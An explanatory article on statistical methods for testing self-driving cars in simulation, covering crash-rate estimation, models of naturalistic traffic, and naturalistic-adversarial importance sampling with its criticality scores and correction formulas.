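# Naturalistic-adversarial traffic and evolutionary search in the testing of self-driving cars

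## Why are self-driving cars tested in artificially dangerous traffic?

Self-driving cars crash too rarely in ordinary traffic for ordinary driving to test them quickly, so researchers turned to methods that put the cars in danger far more often. Two such methods, used mostly in computer simulation, are naturalistic-adversarial traffic and evolutionary search. In naturalistic-adversarial traffic, the simulated vehicles behave as human drivers do, except that at selected moments a selected vehicle becomes more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in close ahead. The tester records how much the likelihood was raised and uses this to correct the measured crash rate. In evolutionary search, an algorithm repeatedly varies traffic situations and keeps the most dangerous ones until it finds some in which the car fails.

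### The driving system and its tests

Testers examine the driving system, which is the self-driving software in a real or simulated car. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual layout of a Level 4 system, one that needs no human help inside a fixed area. The software uses a detailed map and data from cameras, radar, laser scanners and satellite positioning to work out where the car is (localization), what surrounds it (perception) and where other road users are heading (prediction). A planning module then computes a short stretch of path, and a control module turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can test the parts separately, for instance by feeding altered photographs to the object detector. This takes fewer resources but misses how the parts interact,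 so many safety tests run the whole system.

The ego vehicle is the car that carries the driving system under test. The tester controls all the other vehicles, which are called background vehicles. A scenario is a short stretch of traffic, fully specified by the road, the starting positions, and the behavior of each background road user. For example, the ego vehicle might travel at 30 meters per second on a straight two-lane highway while a background vehicle, 20 meters ahead in the next lane and moving at 25 meters per second, pulls across in front of it. If the tester gives ranges instead of exact values, such as a gap of 10 to 50 meters, they define a family of scenarios, and a search method can look for the dangerous ones.

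Not every dangerous scenario ends in a crash, so testers also measure how close the vehicles came to crashing. The most common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit if both kept their present speed and path. In the example, the gap is 20 meters and closes at 5 meters per second, so the time to collision is about four seconds once the background vehicle has changed lanes. Near misses are much more frequent than crashes and so easier to study, but a low time to collision is only an indication of risk. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) insist on distinguishing violations that testers observe from risks that they infer from such measures.

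Self-driving cars are tested on public roads, on closed tracks or in simulators, which differ mainly in how much the tester controls. Traffic on a public road is real, but the tester controls almost none of it. On a track, the tester can script the other vehicles but must build each scene physically, and some scenes are too dangerous to build. In a simulator, the tester controls everything, including the map and the weather, and a crash causes no injury or damage. However, the simulator's traffic and sensor data may not resemble the real thing.

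### How many tests does a crash rate take?

The obvious way to measure a self-driving car's safety is to let it drive in realistic traffic and count the crashes. Statisticians call this crude Monte Carlo estimation. Testers run n independent tests, count the m that end in a crash, and estimate p, the probability of a crash per test, as m/n. The method is sound regardless of the traffic or how the driving system works, but it requires too many tests.

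That number follows from a few lines of arithmetic. Each test ends in a crash with probability p, so the estimate m/n has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which for a very small p is practically p/n. A 90% confidence interval reaches 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the estimate, so half its width is 1.645 × √(p/n). Dividing by p gives the relative half-width, the uncertainty as a fraction of the thing measured:

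relative half-width ≈ 1.645 / √(np)

Studies in this field usually stop testing when the relative half-width falls to 0.3, meaning that the estimate is good to within about 30%. Setting the expression equal to 0.3 gives np = (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30, and hence

n ≈ 30/p.

Since np is the expected number of crashes, the rule amounts to driving until the car has crashed about thirty times, or about 270 times for a relative half-width of 0.1.

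That is manageable for a poor driver. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) reports 5 million simulated 400-meter tests of a simple driving model, with 276 crashes. The estimated rate is 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per test, with a relative half-width of about 0.1 by the formula above. The same model then drove another 5 million tests in the traffic of a standard simulator, SUMO, and never crashed. SUMO's designers had built its traffic to be free of accidents, so this result was not evidence that the car was safe. Counting crashes works only if the simulated traffic is as dangerous as real traffic.

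A car that is twice as safe takes twice as long to measure, because it crashes half as often. In an experiment by Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), reported in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, the safer of two driving models had a crash probability of about 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test. Estimating that probability to a relative half-width of 0.3 should take n = 30 / (1.58 × 10⁻⁷), or about 1.9 × 10⁸ tests. At 400 meters each, those tests would cover about 47 million miles, which would take a single simulated car about 90 years at a steady 60 miles per hour in a simulator no faster than real time. The experiment reached that precision somewhat sooner, after 1.41 × 10⁸ tests, but the stopping point depends on when roughly the thirtieth crash occurs, and chance typically shifts that by nearly a fifth.

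### Counting miles on the road

The best-known version of this calculation is for real miles and comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, using as its benchmark the American death rate of 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet that never killed anyone would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. Estimating the rate to within 20% with the same confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths, by the same formula as above with different constants. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes about 11 billion miles. If 100 cars drove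 day and night at 25 miles per hour, they would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion.

Those durations are now out of date because the fleets have grown. Google's, the largest example in the report, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Its successor, Waymo, opened its driverless taxis to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing the service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, the company announced nearly 250 square miles of further coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California alone, it provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record,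 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Baidu runs a similar service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan and other Chinese cities.

At that volume, a company can simply count its more common crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) uses a figure of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile for the average human driver, which works out to 30 crashes in 10 million miles. If a ride averages only three miles, Waymo's passengers in California cover that distance in a little over two months. Deaths are much rarer, and measuring their rate still takes billions of miles. The larger difficulty is that road mileage accumulates after the public is already riding, and it describes only the software that drove those miles. Feng and colleagues point out that a changed configuration may need to be tested again from the start. Fleet mileage is therefore little help to a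 developer who wants to know within a day whether an update made the car more dangerous.

### The curse of rarity

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that this shortage of crashes hampers the building of self-driving cars as much as the testing. Dangerous events are rare and depend on a great many variables, such as weather, road layout, and the behavior of everyone nearby, so nearly all the data that a car collects contain very little information about them. The problem gets worse as the system becomes safer, because there are fewer dangerous events to learn from. Engineers often speak of a "long tail" of unusual situations that a car must handle, but Liu and Feng think the phrase is misleading because the shape of the distribution hardly matters.

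Liu and Feng make the point mathematically for deep learning, the technique behind much driving software. Training a neural network means repeatedly using a batch of examples to estimate the direction in which to adjust its parameters. Suppose that ordinary driving contributes nothing to this estimate on average and that only the dangerous examples carry information. The ordinary examples still add noise. Liu and Feng define rarity r as the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability of a dangerous event, so an event with probability one in a million has r = 6. They prove that using all the data makes the variance of the estimate at least 10^r times what it would be if the noise from ordinary driving were removed. They call this "exponential in the rarity", but 10^r is equal to 1/p, where p is the probability of the event, and the same 1/p appeared in the count of crashes. The proof also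 assumes that the size of the adjustments is unrelated to whether an example is dangerous. Liu and Feng expect this to hold approximately at the start of training and say that the conclusion does not strictly depend on it.

Statisticians have long studied rare events by sampling them more often than they occur and weighting each result to compensate. Traffic involves many variables, however, and Liu and Feng (2022) note in a preprint that the variance of such weighted estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most tests of this kind had been limited to short scenes with a few vehicles. The method can handle a cut-in lasting several seconds, but not an hour of highway driving among hundreds of cars, unless the tester can find the few moments and vehicles that matter and change only those.

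### Measuring a rate and finding failures

People test driving systems for two different reasons. A regulator deciding whether to allow a service wants an estimate, with a margin of error, of how often the system would crash in ordinary traffic. An engineer wants to find the scenarios in which the system fails, in order to study the crashes and fix their causes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, ask for a single test that provides a statistical crash rate and also discovers unanticipated failures, but a test can do well at one of these and be useless for the other.

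Purely natural traffic is suited to measuring a car's crash rate, given enough time, but it is a poor place to look for failures. When Feng and colleagues simulated 2,000 kilometers of it for each of two driving models, neither model crashed, and no background vehicle cut in closely or tried to enter the same lane at the same moment as the tested car. Even the 47 million miles in the earlier example would produce only about thirty crashes, probably mostly of the most common types. A type of failure that causes a tenth of all crashes would appear about three times, and one that causes a hundredth would probably not appear at all.

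Purely adversarial traffic, in which background vehicles do whatever is most likely to cause a crash, has the opposite fault. If a tester writes 1,000 aggressive scenarios and the car crashes in 200 of them, the 20% crash rate depends on which scenarios the tester chose. Another tester might write milder scenarios in which the same car crashes 2% of the time. Converting either figure to crashes per mile would require knowing how often each scenario occurs on real roads and how the car performs in traffic that neither tester included. Running more tests from the first list would only make the 20% estimate more precise.

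Some of those 200 crashes may not be faults in the driving system. Li and colleagues find that most methods built on critical scenarios don't account for the physical limits of the car being tested, such as its maximum braking, and so create situations in which no driving system could avoid a crash. They call the result a false rejection. A list made up entirely of extreme scenarios could also miss much of what goes wrong. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behavior beforehand.

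The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment is meant to find failures and estimate the crash rate in one set of tests. It makes the traffic more dangerous but keeps track of the probabilities, so the tester can still calculate how often the car would crash on the road. Evolutionary search usually looks for failures without estimating that rate. It may find fifty crashes overnight, but dividing them by the number of tests will not give the crash rate on the road.

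## How is ordinary traffic modeled, and how accurate is the model?

A tester who makes traffic more dangerous has to know how dangerous it was before. This comes from a model of ordinary traffic called the naturalistic driving environment (NDE), a simulation in which vehicles act with the probabilities seen in recorded human driving. If those probabilities are wrong, every crash rate calculated from them is also wrong, and running more tests will not correct the error.

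### From recordings to probabilities

Feng and colleagues built their 2021 NDE from two sets of recordings made by the University of Michigan. In the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, 2,842 vehicles covered 34.9 million miles in Ann Arbor, and 98 of them were sedans with a full data recorder. In the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety System project, 108 drivers used sixteen instrumented Honda Accords for over 40 days. The recorders logged each car's position, speed, acceleration, and distance from lane markings and nearby vehicles ten times a second.

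The team kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 meters per second (about 45 to 90 miles per hour), on dry roads in daylight. This left about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes, which they sorted into six driving situations. Two are driving with an open road ahead and following another car. The other four are lane changes: cutting in ahead of another vehicle, and changing lanes with no, one or two adjacent vehicles.

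In each situation, a driver can make up to 33 maneuvers. They can change lanes to the left or right, or stay in the lane with one of 31 accelerations, from braking at 4 m/s² to speeding up at 2 m/s² in steps of 0.2. The team calculated the probability of each maneuver, called its exposure frequency, from the recordings. For example, they found all the moments when a driver was traveling at 30 meters per second, 30 meters behind a car at the same speed, and calculated the share in which the driver braked at 0.4 m/s².

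The simulation begins by placing vehicles on the road, with speeds and gaps drawn from the recordings. Every second, the program looks up the probabilities for each vehicle's situation and uses them to pick a maneuver at random. All the vehicles then move at once. A lane change always takes one second and happens at constant speed.

The probability of a whole stretch of traffic, x, is then

P(x) = P(s(0)) × ∏ P(u(k) | s(k))

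where s(k) is the position and speed of every vehicle at time step k, u(k) is the set of maneuvers that the background vehicles make at that step, and ∏ means multiplying over all the steps. In words, it is the probability of the starting arrangement, times the probability of each second's maneuvers given where everyone was at that second. The ego vehicle's position is part of s(k), but its maneuvers are not part of u(k), because the driving system under test chooses them.

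### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that drivers respond only to the present moment (the Markov property), but real drivers' behavior also depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a driver looks down at a phone and does not react to a slowing car ahead for four seconds. If the recordings give a 1% chance of not reacting in any one second, the model puts the chance of four such seconds in a row at 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. But a driver who misses the first second because of a phone will almost certainly miss the next three, so the true chance could be thousands of times higher.

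Feng and colleagues also assume that within each second the background vehicles choose their maneuvers independently, so P(u(k) | s(k)) is itself a product, with one factor per vehicle. If one car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing lanes and its neighbor has a 1 in 100 chance of braking, the model gives the combination a chance of 1 in 100,000. That is too low if both drivers are reacting to the same obstacle on the road. The model also assumes that each vehicle responds only to certain neighbors. For example, a following car responds only to the car in front.

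To check the result, the team simulated about 20,000 kilometers of traffic and found that its speeds and bumper-to-bumper gaps were very similar to those in the recordings. Two standard driving models, with settings that other researchers had fitted to data from Virginia and Shanghai, produced unnaturally narrow ranges of speeds and gaps. This comparison was rough, though, because the team had no access to the Virginia and Shanghai recordings.

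Before the paper was published, one reviewer objected that simulated environments tend to be heavily biased compared with the real world, and that no real-world experiment supported the proof that the method was unbiased. The team conceded that all the experiments were simulations, and mentioned an earlier system of theirs in which a real car drives on a test track among virtual vehicles. That system makes the car more realistic but not the traffic, since a model still has to control the virtual vehicles.

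Another reviewer asked whether the method finds the types of crash that happen on real roads. The published paper compares five crash types. After correction, their rates in the more dangerous traffic agree with those in the NDE. This is a good check of the correction, but it doesn't show whether crashes in the NDE are like real ones. Reviewers also thought that highway traffic with identical cars was too simple. Feng and colleagues accept that the case was simplified, but argue that the method extends to cities and other road users given enough data.

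### Small errors add up

A traffic model's small errors from second to second can add up to a large error over time. If simulated drivers accelerate by 0.01 m/s² too much on average, and nothing corrects their speed, they will be going 6 m/s too fast after ten minutes.

*Simulating Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, 2023), a doctoral dissertation by a coauthor of the 2021 paper, measured this effect in a similar model based on the same two sets of recordings. Yan simulated a three-lane highway for 15 minutes at a time and compared the traffic with the recordings by Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The distance was 0.786 for speed, slightly worse than for the standard models in SUMO, and a much better 0.237 for the gaps between vehicles.

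Yan's remedy uses the Markov property, that each second depends only on the one before, to calculate the share of time vehicles will spend at each speed in the long run without running the simulation. A solver then looks for the smallest change to the acceleration probabilities that makes those shares match the recordings. This cut the Hellinger distance for speed to 0.147. The solver did not target gaps or lane changes. The distance for gaps fell only from 0.237 to 0.197, but lane changes occurred about as often as on real highways, once every 4.86 kilometers compared with once every 4.45.

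None of this concerns crashes, and the recordings could hardly have shown whether the model gets those right. Yan puts the filtered data at about 8,200 hours of driving, or around 550,000 miles at 30 meters per second. Feng and colleagues use an average of one highway crash per 479,000 miles for American drivers, so the dataset should contain about one crash. The crashes in the simulation come from combining, in sequence, maneuvers that drivers mostly made safely.

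### A neural model of a roundabout

Yan's second model, NeuralNDE, covers a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth highest crash rate in Michigan. It was trained on data from roadside sensors, which tracked about 17,000 road users over seven hours on one day in May 2021. The model is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, but it processes vehicles instead of words. From the last two seconds of all the vehicles' movements, it predicts a range of likely positions for each vehicle over the next two seconds, and the simulator draws from that range. Using two seconds of history loosens the Markov assumption. The independence assumption partly remains because the network processes all the vehicles together but its training formula multiplies their separate probabilities.

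*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, the published version, explains that imitation alone gives unrealistically high crash rates because the training data contain too few dangerous moments. Yan therefore added a safety network that pushes vehicles apart when they are about to collide. He also added a "conflict critic" that sometimes lets the collision happen, with a probability tuned to real crash records. If crashes are twice as frequent in the simulation as at the real roundabout, the tuning halves that probability, and it repeats this adjustment until the rates agree. A second step adjusts the probability separately for rear-end, angle and sideswipe crashes.

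After tuning, the simulated rate was 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometer and the real rate was 1.21 × 10⁻⁴. The real rate is based on only 14 crashes in 116,000 kilometers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. The two rates differ by about 3%, but the tuning was designed to make them match, and the real rate is much too uncertain to confirm a match that close.

The results that Yan did not tune are more informative. Of the 520 crashes police recorded at the roundabout from 2016 to 2020, 498 caused no injury and 22 caused minor injuries. The simulated crashes were similarly mild. Simulated near misses also matched real ones in the distance between vehicles and in the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. The Hellinger distances for all these comparisons were below 0.1.

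Yan also tested the model without its safety network. Speeds and distances matched the recordings slightly better, with the Hellinger distance falling from 0.040 to 0.037 for speeds and from 0.031 to 0.030 for distances, but the crash rate was several orders of magnitude too high. A traffic model can therefore pass the kind of check that Feng and colleagues used in 2021 and still be useless for estimating crashes.

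### Adding human error

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add driver errors to the simulation directly. They start from a classification of crash causes in which 41% are recognition errors (the driver fails to notice something), 33% are decision errors, 11% are performance errors such as poor control of the car, and 7% are related to sleep. At each time step, each simulated vehicle has some probability of neglecting one of its six nearest neighbors for a set duration. It might then hit the neglected vehicle or pull out in front of it. Because the neglect lasts, simulating the driver with the phone no longer requires four separate unlikely events.

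Neglect is the only mechanism the paper describes, and it fits recognition errors best. A driver who sees the oncoming car and turns left anyway, expecting it to slow down, has made a decision error. Neglect might produce the same crash, but it would not reproduce how that driver approaches it, such as by creeping forward or accelerating hard through the gap.

The team then adjusts the error probabilities until the simulated crashes resemble the real ones. Suppose there are several kinds of error, numbered i, and several types of crash, numbered k. If A(k,i) is the amount that error i contributes to the frequency of crash type k, and the team multiplies the probability of error i by a factor I(i), the simulated frequency of that crash type should be

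R̂(k) = Σ A(k,i) × I(i)

summed over the errors. A solver chooses the factors that make the total gap between these simulated frequencies and the recorded ones as small as possible, with every factor between 0.5 and 2. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly.

The method assumes that crashes are proportional to errors, so doubling neglect would double crashes. But if a crash happens only when two drivers neglect each other at once, doubling neglect would quadruple crashes. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the proportionality holds only for small changes, so they limit the factors, rerun the simulation and repeat.

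The traffic comes from TeraSim, an open-source platform that *TeraSim* (Liu, 2025) describes as a tool for finding unknown unsafe events and estimating crash rates. It connects to the driving software under test and to other programs that simulate the physics. For the 2026 tests, the team used it to simulate Mcity, the University of Michigan's closed test track, which has six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports that the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's records from 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations also resembled Ann Arbor's.

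### Is a matching crash rate good evidence?

The close match between the simulated crashes and the records is weak evidence that the simulation is faithful, because the calibration is meant to produce that match. Part II treats it as confirmation, but a poor model of driver behavior could pass the same test if it had a setting that controlled how often crashes occurred.

It is also doubtful whether 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ is the right target, because it is an average for Michigan and crash rates vary widely from place to place. Yan's roundabout had 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometer, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per mile, which is 65 times the state's average. That case is extreme, since the roundabout is among the worst in the state and the figure counts only the distance driven within it. But a small network with many intersections and roundabouts should probably have more crashes per mile than the state as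 a whole, so a good model of it might well miss the target. Nobody can check this, because the network is a closed test track with no ordinary traffic. Part II also shows the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights, but has no real data to compare them with.

A simulation can match the correct human crash rate and still misrepresent the rare interactions that produce it. Suppose that on real roads a driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and that a human driver fails to avoid a crash in 3% of these cases, which gives 3 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile. Now suppose that in the simulation the cut-ins are ten times rarer but much closer, and that a human crashes in 30% of them. The human crash rate is the same. A self-driving car with quick reactions might crash in only 0.1% of the milder cut-ins but in 20% of the close ones, where there is no room to brake. Its crash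 rate would then be 1 × 10⁻⁷ per mile on the road but 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the simulation, which is twenty times the real rate.

Matching the crash types only narrows the possibilities, because both kinds of cut-in could end in the same type of crash. Checks on near misses and severity, like Yan's, are better because they depend on how close together the vehicles were and how fast they were going. A stronger test would be to calibrate a model at some intersections and see whether it predicts the crash rates at others.

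### What a wrong traffic model does to the crash rate

A driving system's crash rate is its chance of crashing in each possible stretch of traffic, multiplied by the probability of that stretch and summed over all stretches. Errors in the traffic model therefore cause errors in the estimated crash rate. If a dangerous maneuver is half as common in the model as on the road, the estimated rate of crashes caused by that maneuver alone will be half the true rate. If a crash requires three unusual maneuvers and the model halves the probability of each, the estimated rate will be one eighth of the true rate.

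The margin of error that testers report does not include these errors, because they are in the simulated traffic itself. A relative half-width of 0.3 covers only random sampling error. Importance sampling, the statistical correction for deliberately dangerous traffic, does not fix them either, since it recovers the crash rate in the NDE. Estimates described as "unbiased" in these papers are unbiased only relative to the NDE.

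The most serious errors occur when a model gives a possible maneuver a probability of zero. Cars in the 2021 model never brake harder than 4 m/s², about half of what a car can do in an emergency on a dry road, so a driving system tested in it never meets a car ahead that brakes at full force. A maneuver missing from the recordings also has a probability of zero, and multiplying that by any factor leaves it at zero. Yan's highway model smooths the counts, which can give some of these maneuvers a nonzero probability, but that probability then depends on the smoothing rule.

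People may also drive differently around self-driving cars than around other drivers. Yan assumes that a self-driving car has a negligible effect on how others drive, and calls for more research on this. If drivers learn that self-driving cars always yield, they may cut in front of them more often than they cut in front of each other, and recordings of human traffic would then understate the danger.

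How much errors in the traffic model matter depends on the question being asked. In the 2026 tests, the open-source driving system Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often as the average human driver, so a traffic model that was wrong by a factor of five would not change the conclusion that Autoware is less safe. For a system about as safe as a human, the same error could reverse the conclusion. When a developer compares two versions of the same software in the same modeled traffic, much of the error cancels out, provided that both versions tend to crash in the same kinds of situation.

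## How are the critical vehicle and the critical moment chosen?

Once testers have a model of ordinary traffic, they have to decide which parts of it to make dangerous. Feng and colleagues change the behavior of at most one vehicle at a time, and only in the seconds when that vehicle could cause a crash. They argue that this is enough because most crashes involve few vehicles and are over quickly. In the United States in 2018, about 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries happened in crashes involving one or two vehicles.

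To produce this altered traffic, called the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE), the program must measure how dangerous each vehicle is at each moment.

### Scoring the vehicles

Once per simulated second, the program looks at the background vehicles near the ego vehicle and gives a score, called criticality, to every maneuver that each of them could make:

V(u|s) = P(u|s) × P(A|s,u)

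Here s is the position and speed of every vehicle, u is the maneuver, and A is a crash between the ego vehicle and that background vehicle. The first factor is the maneuver's exposure frequency, which is taken directly from the traffic model. The second is the maneuver challenge, the probability that the maneuver would lead to a crash, immediately or some seconds later.

Most maneuvers score zero because they are harmless or because drivers never make them in that situation. Ranking maneuvers by challenge alone would favor ones that almost no driver attempts, while ranking them by exposure frequency alone would favor ordinary driving.

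The program then adds up the scores of each vehicle's maneuvers:

C(s) = Σ V(u|s)

Since a vehicle makes exactly one maneuver per second, this sum is the predicted probability that the vehicle will crash with the ego vehicle if everyone keeps driving naturally. If the highest sum is above a threshold, that second is a critical moment, and the vehicle with that sum becomes the critical vehicle, which the papers call the principal other vehicle. All the other vehicles keep their natural probabilities. If no vehicle is above the threshold, all the traffic behaves naturally for that second.

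Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 meters per second. Car A is 20 meters ahead in the next lane and going more slowly, and car B is ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane. The probability that car A cuts in during the next second is 0.001, and a cut-in would lead to a crash with probability 0.2. The probability that car B brakes hard is 0.01, and hard braking would lead to a crash with probability 0.005. If neither car can do anything else dangerous, car A's criticality is 0.0002 and car B's is 0.00005. Hard braking is ten times as likely as the cut-in but only one fortieth as likely to cause a crash, so car A is the critical vehicle.

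### Predicting whether a maneuver leads to a crash

The maneuver challenge is hard to calculate because it depends on how the driving system will respond, and the tester usually can't see inside the system. Trying every maneuver on the real system would require the tests that the method is meant to avoid. Feng and colleagues therefore predict the response with a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the driving system. They built theirs from two models common in traffic research.

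The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the surrogate's speed. Its acceleration is

a = a_max × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where v is its speed, v₀ the speed it would choose on an open road, s the gap to the car ahead, and s* the gap it is aiming for. That desired gap grows with speed, and grows further when the car ahead is slower. With the settings that Feng and colleagues list in their supplement, which include a desired speed of 35 meters per second and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a surrogate following another car at 30 meters per second would settle about 74 meters behind it.

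The other model, MOBIL, handles lane changes. It compares how hard the surrogate could accelerate in each lane and gives the effect on the cars behind a weight of one tenth. MOBIL normally produces a yes-or-no decision, but Feng and colleagues made it random because they didn't know what the tested car would do. The probability of a lane change rises linearly from 2 × 10⁻⁸ when there is no gain to 0.9 when the gain is 1 m/s² or more, so a gain of 0.5 m/s² gives about a 45% chance.

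For one car following another, the team calculated the maneuver challenge by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from repeated trials how much reward each action eventually brings. The reward was 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward of a maneuver is the probability that it ends in a crash. The program's only inputs were the background vehicle's speed, the gap, and the difference in speed, and the learning took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Feng and colleagues compare the result to the value network in AlphaGo, which estimated the chance of winning from a given Go position.

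These estimates account for what may happen in later seconds. Suppose car B's hard braking is dangerous only if it brakes hard again in the next second, which has a probability of 0.01, and that braking again causes a crash half the time. The challenge of the first braking is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, as in the example.

For lane changes, the program looks one second ahead and then falls back on the car-following estimates. It averages over the maneuvers that the ego vehicle might make:

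P(A|s,u) ≈ Σ P(u₀|s) × P(S|s,u,u₀)

where u₀ is the ego vehicle's maneuver as the surrogate predicts it, and S is a crash between the background vehicle and the surrogate. In the paper's own illustration, the background vehicle is ahead in the lane to the left and can stay there or move right, while the ego vehicle can stay in its lane or move to either side. That makes six combinations, and only two of them put one car in front of the other in the same lane: the background vehicle moves right while the ego vehicle stays, or the ego vehicle moves left while the background vehicle stays. The other four contribute nothing.

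Car A's cut-in works the same way. If the surrogate has an 80% chance of staying in its lane, and the car-following estimate gives a 25% chance of a crash from the position after the cut-in, the challenge is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2.

### Changing the critical vehicle's behavior

The program replaces the critical vehicle's natural probabilities with a mixture:

q(u|s) = ε × P(u|s) + (1 − ε) × V(u|s)/C(s)

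Dividing each maneuver's score V by the vehicle's total C gives probabilities that add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, V/C is the probability of each maneuver given that the vehicle will crash with the ego vehicle. So with probability 1 − ε, the critical vehicle does what the surrogate estimates it would do in the rare runs that end in a crash, and with probability ε it drives as usual.

In the example, the cut-in is car A's only dangerous maneuver, so its share V/C is 1. With ε = 0.5, the cut-in's new probability is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.5005. The cut-in is now about 500 times as likely, while car B still brakes hard with a probability of 0.01. The program records the old and new probabilities, which lets the tester correct the crash rate afterwards.

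The main reason to mix in natural behavior is that the surrogate is an imperfect copy of the driving system. It will sometimes rate a maneuver as harmless when the real system would crash. With ε = 0, the critical vehicle would never make that maneuver, so the crash would never happen and no correction could recover it. Any ε above zero ensures that every maneuver possible in natural traffic remains possible in the altered traffic. Statisticians call this mixing defensive importance sampling.

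Feng and colleagues tried three values of ε on two simulated cars. AV-I runs on the same two models as the surrogate, but with different settings. AV-II is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to drive fast without crashing. The figures below are the number of 400-meter tests needed to reach a relative half-width of 0.3. Those for the altered traffic are averages over ten repetitions.

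| Tested car | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | Natural traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-I | 185,000 | 152,000 | 114,000 | 43,900,000 |
| AV-II | 9,400 | 2,270 | 6,010 | 141,000,000 |

All three values of ε save an enormous number of tests, so the exact choice matters little. AV-I did best with 0.5 and AV-II with 0.3, which is a little surprising. If ε protects against a poor surrogate, AV-I should need a smaller value than AV-II, because AV-I is built from the same equations as the surrogate. The difference may be partly due to chance, since the number of tests varies a good deal between repetitions. Feng and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a safe choice.

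One drawback of the formula is that it ignores the size of the danger. Because it divides by C, a vehicle with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash gets the same push as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, as long as it is the most dangerous vehicle at that moment and above the threshold. If car A were absent, car B would be the critical vehicle, and its probability of braking hard would rise from 0.01 to 0.505, even though only one such braking in 200 leads to a crash. The paper suggests zero as an example of a threshold. A higher one would prevent these wasted interventions, but the crashes they might have caused would then occur only as often as in natural traffic.

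### How much of the traffic changes

The program rarely intervenes. In simulations of 2,000 kilometers for each tested car, it adjusted a background vehicle's maneuver 6.51 times per mile for AV-I and 5.43 times per mile for AV-II, or once every eight to ten seconds at 30 meters per second. The nearest vehicles, up to eight within 120 meters of the tested car, made 381 maneuvers per mile for AV-I and 351 for AV-II, so the program adjusted about 1.7% and 1.5% of them.

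A 400-meter test of AV-I contains about 95 maneuvers by nearby vehicles, and the program changes one or two of them. Weighted estimates get noisier as more variables are altered, so Feng and colleagues avoid most of this noise by leaving the other maneuvers unchanged.

With those few changes, there were many more crashes and close cut-ins than in natural traffic, and a background vehicle and the tested car entered the same lane at once much more often. Cars close ahead braked harder than 3 m/s² about as often as in natural traffic. That fits the example above, in which hard braking is common but rarely causes a crash. It may also be because the traffic model limits braking to 4 m/s², which leaves an attentive follower time to react.

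### A different formula in the 2026 tests

The tests of Autoware, the open-source driving system, use the same scores, with a model of human driving as the surrogate and a threshold of zero. But the formula that Liu, Wang and colleagues print in Part I of their study for the altered probabilities is different:

q(u|s) = ε × V(u|s)/C(s), with ε = 3000

This can't be right as printed, because the shares V/C add up to 1, so these "probabilities" add up to 3,000. According to the text, the setting is in line with the 2021 paper, where ε was the share of natural behavior and the values tested in altered traffic were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

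The study's May 2025 preprint, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that 3,000 is a multiplier. The preprint, which the team later split into two parts, gives the same crash rate from the same number of runs. The program multiplies the natural probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, but never raises it above 0.1 at intersections or 0.01 elsewhere. A collision with a natural probability of one in 100,000 would rise to 0.03 at an intersection but only to 0.01 at a roundabout. Presumably the remaining probability goes to natural behavior.

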